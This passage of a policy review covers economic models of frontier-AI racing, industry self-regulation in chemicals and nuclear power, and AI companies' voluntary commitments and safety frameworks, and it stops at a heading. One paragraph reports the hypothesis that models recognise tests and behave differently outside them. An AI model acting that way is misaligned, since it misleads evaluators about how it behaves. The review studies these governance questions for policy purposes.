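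Voluntary restraint is easier to sustain in this model when the hazard is greater or developers are more patient. Faster progress on safety also helps, because developers give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the numerical case, one cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1.0 to 0.2. The effective hazard may also fall, but by proportionally less than the cutoffs.

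Restraint also has to begin early enough. If the leading company is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing even in the equilibrium that otherwise leads to pacing, because a pause would have to last until safety caught up, and the systems it had already built would remain dangerous until then. On these assumptions, a company that plans to race now and slow down once the danger is obvious may by then no longer benefit from slowing down.

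### What rivals cannot see

Companies in the middle range can hold each other to pacing by each threatening to race from then on if the other breaks away. The threat works only if a company quickly notices that its rival has broken away. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late.

Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. A company's new capability stays hidden, and earns nothing, for a fixed lag L before deployment. A company that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. It keeps that lead because the rival cannot go faster than full speed.

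In the numerical case, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400. Breaking away is worth 0.345 with no lag, the same as joint racing, 0.377 with a lag of 0.25, and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Once the lag exceeds about 0.61, breaking away is worth more than pacing, so pacing breaks down.

Disclosure matters only in that middle range. Below the lower cutoff, companies would not pace even if they could fully observe each other's progress, and at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing however long the lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The evaluator helps by promptly telling competitors that nobody has broken away, so one that reported only to the company's own board would not have this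 effect.

Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, a company that stops developing can never restart, and each company suspects that its rival might never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational companies rarely race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and a little more transparency can make stopping harder. A company that can soon see whether its rival has stopped would rather wait than stop first, and so would the rival. Stopping first is worth the risk only once detection becomes faster still.

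Fudenberg and Koh also find that competing companies never stop earlier than a monopolist would, even if each sees immediately when the other stops. Rivals in this model are therefore at most as cautious as the monopolist in the previous section, which already took more risk than society would want.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because it concerns a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond. Competitors would learn both from a report on a company's internal models, so disclosure could help or hurt. It seems most likely to help where companies already expect each other to hold back, because then mostly bad news would change their plans.

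### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. He models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N companies chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out every company's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps its ordinary value and one also wins a large commercial prize. Companies that finish sooner are more likely to win it.

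Suppose one of N companies is considering one more month of delay. If all N companies took that month, the industry's total hazard over the period would fall by V. If only one company takes it, the hazard falls by V/N, because only one of the N sources of danger has slowed down.

A month's delay costs the company a month's interest, r, because it receives its stake later, and also lowers the company's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1 + κ, where κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. With three companies and κ = 0.075, a month's delay cuts a company's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, so the lower chance costs the company about 2.5% of what it expects to receive. In general, this cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of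 companies and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

The company accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

For three companies and an interest rate of 0.25% a month, the hurdle is the sum of

- 0.25% for the interest itself,
- 0.50% because each company counts only a third of the hazard its delay removes, and
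- 7.5% for the contest over the prize.

A racing company's threshold for accepting delay is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the companies wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard. The threshold is then only the monthly interest of 0.25%. A racing company therefore rejects any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than 33 times the amount required under the common rule.

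The 7.5% is partly a product of how Gan calibrated the model. He assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power for research, then set κ to the value that makes them do so. He acknowledges that this largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. His calculations do show that, if companies really raced that hard despite so much danger, interest and the uncounted hazard could not explain it.

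His other inputs are also illustrative. The main case takes its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the exercise at 25%, which another group of forecasters gave as the chance of AI takeover by 2100.

| | 75% assumed risk | 25% assumed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when three companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
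| Computing power spent on research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Racing company's hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| That hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |

The common rule in the 75% case nearly halts development. It stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47%.

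The figures also depend on assuming a fairly high risk. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes companies spend exactly half of their computing power on research, because they would spend more than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume a takeoff at full speed. At the risk levels many researchers estimate, the contest would not be needed to explain the race.

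### One careful company, or more safety spending

Suppose the risk is 75% and only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace. Its rivals slow down somewhat, cutting the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By Gan's formulas, the careful company's chance of the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%, which few boards would accept for long.

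More modest restraint by the company achieves only a slightly larger share of what a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%. That drop is 30% of the one a common rule at 10% would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up rather than slowing down.

Devoting more computing power to safety lowers the risk, but competition offsets part of the benefit. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%. Without the rule, racing companies respond to the extra safety by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all their remaining computing power. They do so because once safety research has removed much of the hazard, another month of delay removes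 less, so fewer months of delay are worthwhile to them.

In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements he tries, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Better safety research still lowers the risk, but a company that reports a safety breakthrough may also be about to go faster.

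Gan applies this to the White House Accord, which calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies move. In his model, the accord would not slow the race, since each company would gain just as much from a month's head start as before. It could lower the risk if audits led to more or better safety work, within the limits above. Making the same controls compulsory would not slow the race either, because each company could still choose its pace. The model leaves out how well auditors do their job, so it cannot be used to compare strict audits with lax ones.

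More competitors make each company keener to race. If the prize stays the same size relative to each company's ordinary value, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. Armstrong and colleagues mostly found the same, except that more competitors can sometimes make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability.

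Gan finds two arrangements that would slow companies to the coordinated pace. One is a common rule, which would raise questions under antitrust law. The other is for every company to publish all its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear in full the danger that its research added to. Real companies publish late, withhold some findings, and have foreign competitors who would read what they published. Some findings would also be dangerous in themselves, which the model leaves out.

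### Why the two 2026 models disagree about promises

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that one can hold if the hazard is high enough. They disagree mostly because their models differ in what companies can do after one of them cheats.

In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it for the whole takeoff period. A company benefits from breaking a pledge to go slowly because it gets a head start and its rivals never respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can change speed at any time. A company that breaks away gets only a brief lead before its rival starts racing too, and it loses the benefits of joint pacing. Gan accepts that allowing companies to respond over time could change his equilibrium.

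Real companies can revise their research plans within months, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they see each other's internal work late and imperfectly, and when a breach goes unnoticed for a long time, the companies in that model behave much more like those in Gan's. So the practical disagreement is largely about how long a rival could race in secret and whether the others could catch up afterwards.

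Fudenberg and Koh's model also differs in other ways that make promises more likely to work. It has only two companies, so each needs to watch only one rival. Safety improves at a steady rate whatever the companies do, and pacing along the threshold carries no risk. A real company deciding whether to trust a competitor would face much more uncertainty, including about whether it has judged the threshold correctly.

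### What the companies leave out even when they agree

Perfect coordination would close only the gap between what is best for each company and what is best for the industry. Gan's common rule sets the pace that maximises the companies' joint payoff, and he points out that this payoff leaves out losses outside the companies and benefits to consumers. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that a disaster matters to the companies only because it ends their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society.

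How much this matters depends on how large the danger is. In Gan's 75% case, companies that expect to be ruined would almost stop work out of self-interest if they could all do it together, so most of the problem is that they compete. When the danger is smaller, companies have much less selfish reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, both companies earn more by racing at any effective hazard below 0.5. Neither monitoring nor trust would persuade them to slow down, because neither company wants the other to slow down.

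The public might well want the two companies to pace themselves at a lower hazard than the companies would require. In the previous section's example, a company worth $1 trillion could cause $20 trillion of harm. If the two companies' combined stake were likewise a twentieth of what a disaster would destroy, and nobody else gained from the faster pace, society would prefer pacing at roughly a twentieth of the companies' threshold, which in the numerical case means a hazard of about 0.025 instead of 0.5. The benefits of faster AI to everyone else would raise society's threshold, possibly by a lot, but companies that have agreed among themselves have no more reason to calculate it than a single company does.

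## What self-regulation did in other industries

Those models leave out the threat of government intervention, which gives real companies a reason to limit harm to other people even when that harm costs them nothing. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes emerged only in industries that citizens and officials regarded as untrustworthy or unsafe.

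### Just enough to hold off a law

Economists use the term "regulatory threat" for the prospect that the state will impose rules on companies that fail to restrain themselves. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models polluters who join a voluntary agreement because a law might follow if they don't.

For example, suppose a law would cost an industry $10 billion, prevent $30 billion of harm to the public, and have a 40% chance of passing. If the companies do nothing, they expect to pay $4 billion, so they would accept voluntary measures costing up to that much. Voluntary measures are more flexible, so suppose each $1 billion spent on them prevents $4 billion of harm, compared with $3 billion under the law. The public expects $12 billion of benefit from the chance of a law, and voluntary measures costing $3 billion would match that.

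Any deal that costs the companies between $3 billion and $4 billion therefore leaves both sides better off than waiting. Such a deal would prevent $12 to $16 billion of harm, about half of what the law would have prevented. If the chance of a law were 80%, a deal would prevent $24 to $32 billion. How much the companies do depends largely on the strength of the threat, and otherwise on their bargaining skill.

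Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies can deter people from organising to get a law passed by voluntarily doing enough that the law is no longer worth the cost of a campaign. Suppose a campaign in the same example would certainly succeed but would cost the public $6 billion. If the companies spend $6 billion and prevent $24 billion of harm, the law would add only another $6 billion of benefit, so nobody has a reason to campaign. The companies save $4 billion, and the public does as well as it would have after paying for the campaign. The paper sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off in this sense.

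But if the campaign would cost $18 billion, the companies need to prevent only $12 billion of harm. Self-regulation is weakest where the public finds it hardest to organise, and companies can make organising harder by lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and report that companies cut their toxic releases when membership went up. That fits the theory, though members may also put pressure on companies as customers, employees and neighbours.

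The same logic applies to how strictly an industry enforces its rules. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled an industry body, like those that police American stockbrokers, that decides how often to investigate its members for fraud and how to punish them. In their model, a body that serves its members investigates less often than customers would like. If the government can also investigate, the body investigates more often, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. A laboratory experiment, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, supported the model's prediction that government oversight can largely offset the members' market power, even when the government investigates less efficiently than the body.

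An industry's own investigations can also make its customers less careful. In a later model, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that investigations by a self-regulatory body can crowd out the reputational penalty for cheating. The body's members gain from this, and their customers may lose.

A regulatory threat narrows the industry-society gap because it makes companies pay attention to harm they would otherwise ignore. It does less to narrow the firm-industry gap. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that when the threat applies to a whole industry, each company would rather let the others do the work of averting the law. The industry may still avert it if enough companies have so much to lose from the law that they will do the work even when the rest do not.

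Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may also turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. In that case the programme is weak because the threat of regulation was already weak, so the existence of a voluntary programme doesn't show that the threat was strong.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

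In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole American chemical industry lost public trust. Industry polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between companies. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

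Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how a company should organise itself and left the results up to the company. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

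King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation worked. They could do this only because a law already required factories to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Using reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

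Members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was about 6% of the typical spread between companies, which adds up over several years. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members.

When King and Lenox instead compared each company with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their results give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution, and weaker reason to think the programme increased it. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the benefit.

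### Who joins a voluntary programme

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. So were large companies, well-known companies, and companies in dirtier lines of business. Large, well-known companies have an honest reason to join, since they have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, but heavy polluters may join to avoid scrutiny.

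Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the members who will do it the least good. Suppose campaigners cannot see what each plant emits, but can see which companies have signed the code. A clean company gains little by signing, but a dirty one that signs looks the same as the clean ones, and after an accident it can argue in court that it was following accepted practice. Signing also eases the pressure on the dirty company, so it has less reason to clean up. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this problem, moral hazard, as separate from adverse selection. Checking applicants would help with adverse selection, but moral hazard requires checking members for as long as they belong.

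The evidence here suggests adverse selection but does not prove it. King and Lenox did not find that many dirty companies joined the programme after 1990 or that many clean ones left. They also concede that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully.

Selection also makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, they will improve slowly whether or not the programme helps them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey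 does not directly change what the Louisiana plant emits, so any effect it has there should come through membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's published analysis of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that a company such as Dow does not carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically but could not rule out such transfers. An earlier draft, with fewer plants and a measure of pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. It is safer to conclude only that no version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

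### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Responsible Care also covered safety, where its record looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 304 accidents at chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimate that membership cut accidents at members' plants from 4.3 to 1.3 per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%.

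This estimate shows a benefit only after a correction for the kind of company that joins. In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.6 a year per 100 compared with 1.1. The correction implies that members' plants would have had about four times as many accidents as non-members' plants did if their owners had not joined. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main method showed no clear effect on fatal accidents alone.

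If safety did improve while pollution did not, the reason is probably cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention, and that fewer accidents reduce its liability and insurance costs. Workers also have reasons to cooperate. Chief executives had to sign safety reports, and executives from leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. Cutting toxic emissions, by contrast, often means rebuilding part of the plant, and some emissions were legal anyway. Self-regulation seems to have worked where companies already had most of the incentive to improve but needed reminding.

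The improvement may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the benefit went to early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### After outsiders began to check

Outsiders had long complained that nobody could tell whether members followed the codes. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. The group got responses from 58% of the plants, and only 17% of those plants answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were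 willing and able to give the information.

The industry then changed the programme. It told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

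King and Lenox had hoped for this change, which made a second test possible. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants and others before and after 2005. Across 821 plants, certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

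The null result may reflect what the auditors checked. They certified that a company had a system for planning, reviewing and correcting its work, but a company can have an excellent system and still set modest goals. It is also possible that the effect was too small to detect, particularly for accidents, which are uncommon. This is less likely, because the emissions data had been good enough to reveal differences before.

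Responsible Care is only one case, with unusually good data, and other voluntary programmes have a mixed record. Li and colleagues list studies in which factories certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their performance, but also contradictory findings on the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut certain toxic chemicals.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

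American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The best-known study of it is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, including staff from other operators who can recognize a badly run control room. It keeps the plants' grades from the public but has shown them to the operators' chief executives when they meet, so an executive whose plant did poorly has to face peers who have seen the grade. The operators' mutual insurer also takes INPO's assessments into account.

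Embarrassment did not always work. For years INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, to improve its management. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. Early the next year INPO told Philadelphia Electric that its management still had not fundamentally changed, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's private criticism had far more effect after the regulator closed the plant.

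INPO could also take its concerns to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He believed INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute much of the difference between INPO and Responsible Care to the sanctions behind INPO. INPO also had fewer companies to deal with, and its members competed less with one another because the government regulated the electricity business.

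The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for concentrated industries in general. Rees could trace how pressure from INPO changed a particular plant, which emissions data cannot show. But he could not separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's, or from what the operators would have learned from Three Mile Island anyway.

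### Aviation

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They draw on official documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, and recommend that the Frontier Model Forum and national regulators learn from these industries.

One of aviation's voluntary arrangements deals with mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. American pilots can confidentially report their own errors to a system that NASA has run since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. This encourages reporting partly because pilots could otherwise face a penalty.

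Aviation is also an easy case in some respects. An airline's own customers are on board when its aircraft crash, so the airline has a commercial interest in preventing crashes. Airlines fly so often that the industry can learn from many small failures, and an airline can hardly conceal a crash.

### When companies keep the promise

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King later identified three features that distinguish effective programmes. Campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation can coerce members from outside, the programme evaluates compliance clearly and impartially, and members have a forum for negotiating new rules. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council, adds that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on somebody forcing the minority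 of free riders to comply too.

Outside coercion has to be used carefully, though. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, but less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record were also less likely to follow through, with or without such a threat. Perhaps a company that commits under threat mainly wants to avoid the sanctions. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes the argument that a strong threat makes voluntary approaches more effective, but also discusses the disadvantages of threats.

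### How AI developers compare

Responsible Care had about 160 member companies in a chemical industry of about 1,500. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, fewer than nuclear power, which makes it easier for each to watch the others and for one or two to bear more than their share of the cost. This small number is probably the condition most favourable to self-regulation in AI. It will last only while training a frontier model remains too expensive for most companies, and an American self-regulatory body would still leave out foreign developers.

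An American nuclear operator could tell another how to run a reactor more safely and lose few customers by doing so. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and in Gan's model the fear of losing the prize accounts for most of their reluctance to wait. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, mostly asked its members to run existing plants better and never had to persuade them to give up a lead. That is closer to asking AI developers to secure their models than to asking them to delay a model.

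**Shared reputation.** The chemical and nuclear industries each organised themselves after a disaster showed companies that another company's mistake could ruin them. AI developers may share that fear, but some also compete on their reputation for being careful, and a company that expects to keep that reputation after a rival's accident has less reason to police the rival. King and Lenox also point out that an industry protecting its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. If AI developers organised only after a catastrophe comparable to the Bhopal chemical disaster, they would be too late to prevent it.

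Researchers could study Responsible Care because thousands of plants had to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable measure of how much risk AI developers create.

Even with perfect reporting, researchers would have too few catastrophes to measure whether self-regulation prevents them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year) and still could not estimate the effect of membership precisely. Observing five AI developers for ten years would give 50 company-years. At the chemical plants' accident rate, that would mean fewer than one accident, and a catastrophe should be far rarer. A self-regulatory body for AI could therefore appear successful for decades whether or not it had reduced the risk. Researchers would have to rely on smaller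 incidents, near misses, and inspections of what companies actually do. These are useful for risks that give warning, as a badly run reactor often does, but much less useful for failures that are catastrophic the first time they happen.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could report a member to an agency that could close the member's plant. In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum has no such agency to report its members to, and the White House Accord did not create one. The European Union's AI Act gives a public office more authority, but only over a company's business in Europe.

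The threat of future law is harder to judge. Trump's praise for the industry's self-policing suggests he is in no hurry to replace its rules with his own. If that praise lowered the chance of a law in the earlier example from 40% to 10%, the voluntary deal would prevent only $3 to $4 billion of harm instead of $12 to $16 billion. A serious incident could quickly raise the chance again, and companies that expect this have a reason to do more than the current government asks.

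## What AI companies promised and what they kept

In July 2023, seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI, and the commitments have outlasted the administration that asked for them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how far they had kept the commitments.

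### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The companies promised to have staff and outside experts try to make new models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about dangers with each other and with governments. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

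The White House's document was three pages long and did not define success for any of the eight commitments. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose models did not surpass those had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledges, and the others included Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

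A promise to publish a document is easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists ten of the original sixteen companies as having published a framework and four (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) as having failed to. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. Magic and Nvidia, which were not in the original group, also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve.

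### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, lists the safeguards a model with that capability would need, and promises to stop if it cannot put those safeguards in place. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

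Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If a model reaches this threshold, the company applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3. These include protections against theft of the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

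The arrangement relies on tests with clear results, and Anthropic found that its own were often inconclusive. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

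Anthropic was cautious enough to apply the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 despite an ambiguous result, but it admits that the result gave other companies and governments little reason to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that because models can recognise a test, publishing everything about it would still not tell outsiders how the model behaves at other times. This is a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six ways of governing AI.

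### Five frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the overall score.

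| | Identifying risks | Thresholds and measurement | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, drawing on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. But a company that adopted the best provision already in use for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those provisions is evidently workable for at least one developer, but no developer has yet agreed to anything as demanding as all of them together, so 54% may be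 harder to reach than it looks.

#### How precise the trigger is

Meta describes concrete scenarios, such as a model breaking into a company's network without human help, even though the network's software is fully updated and login requires a second proof of identity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* summarises the company's similar "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind covers the widest range of dangers of the twelve, including harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

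xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is for a company to be precise, even when it tries. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If human researchers were running out of ideas and AI exactly made up the shortfall, AI might be doing much of the research without meeting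 this second test. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and concedes that this has been difficult to define.

None of the twelve companies scored as much as 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. This makes it hard for outsiders to argue that a company's threshold is too high, because the company has not committed to a level of risk that the threshold is supposed to guarantee.

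#### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. At OpenAI, leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, and that the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero.

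The checks are weaker still. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shares the full version with at least 200 employees, some of whom might object if the public version were misleading. Its policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

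### What lets a company out

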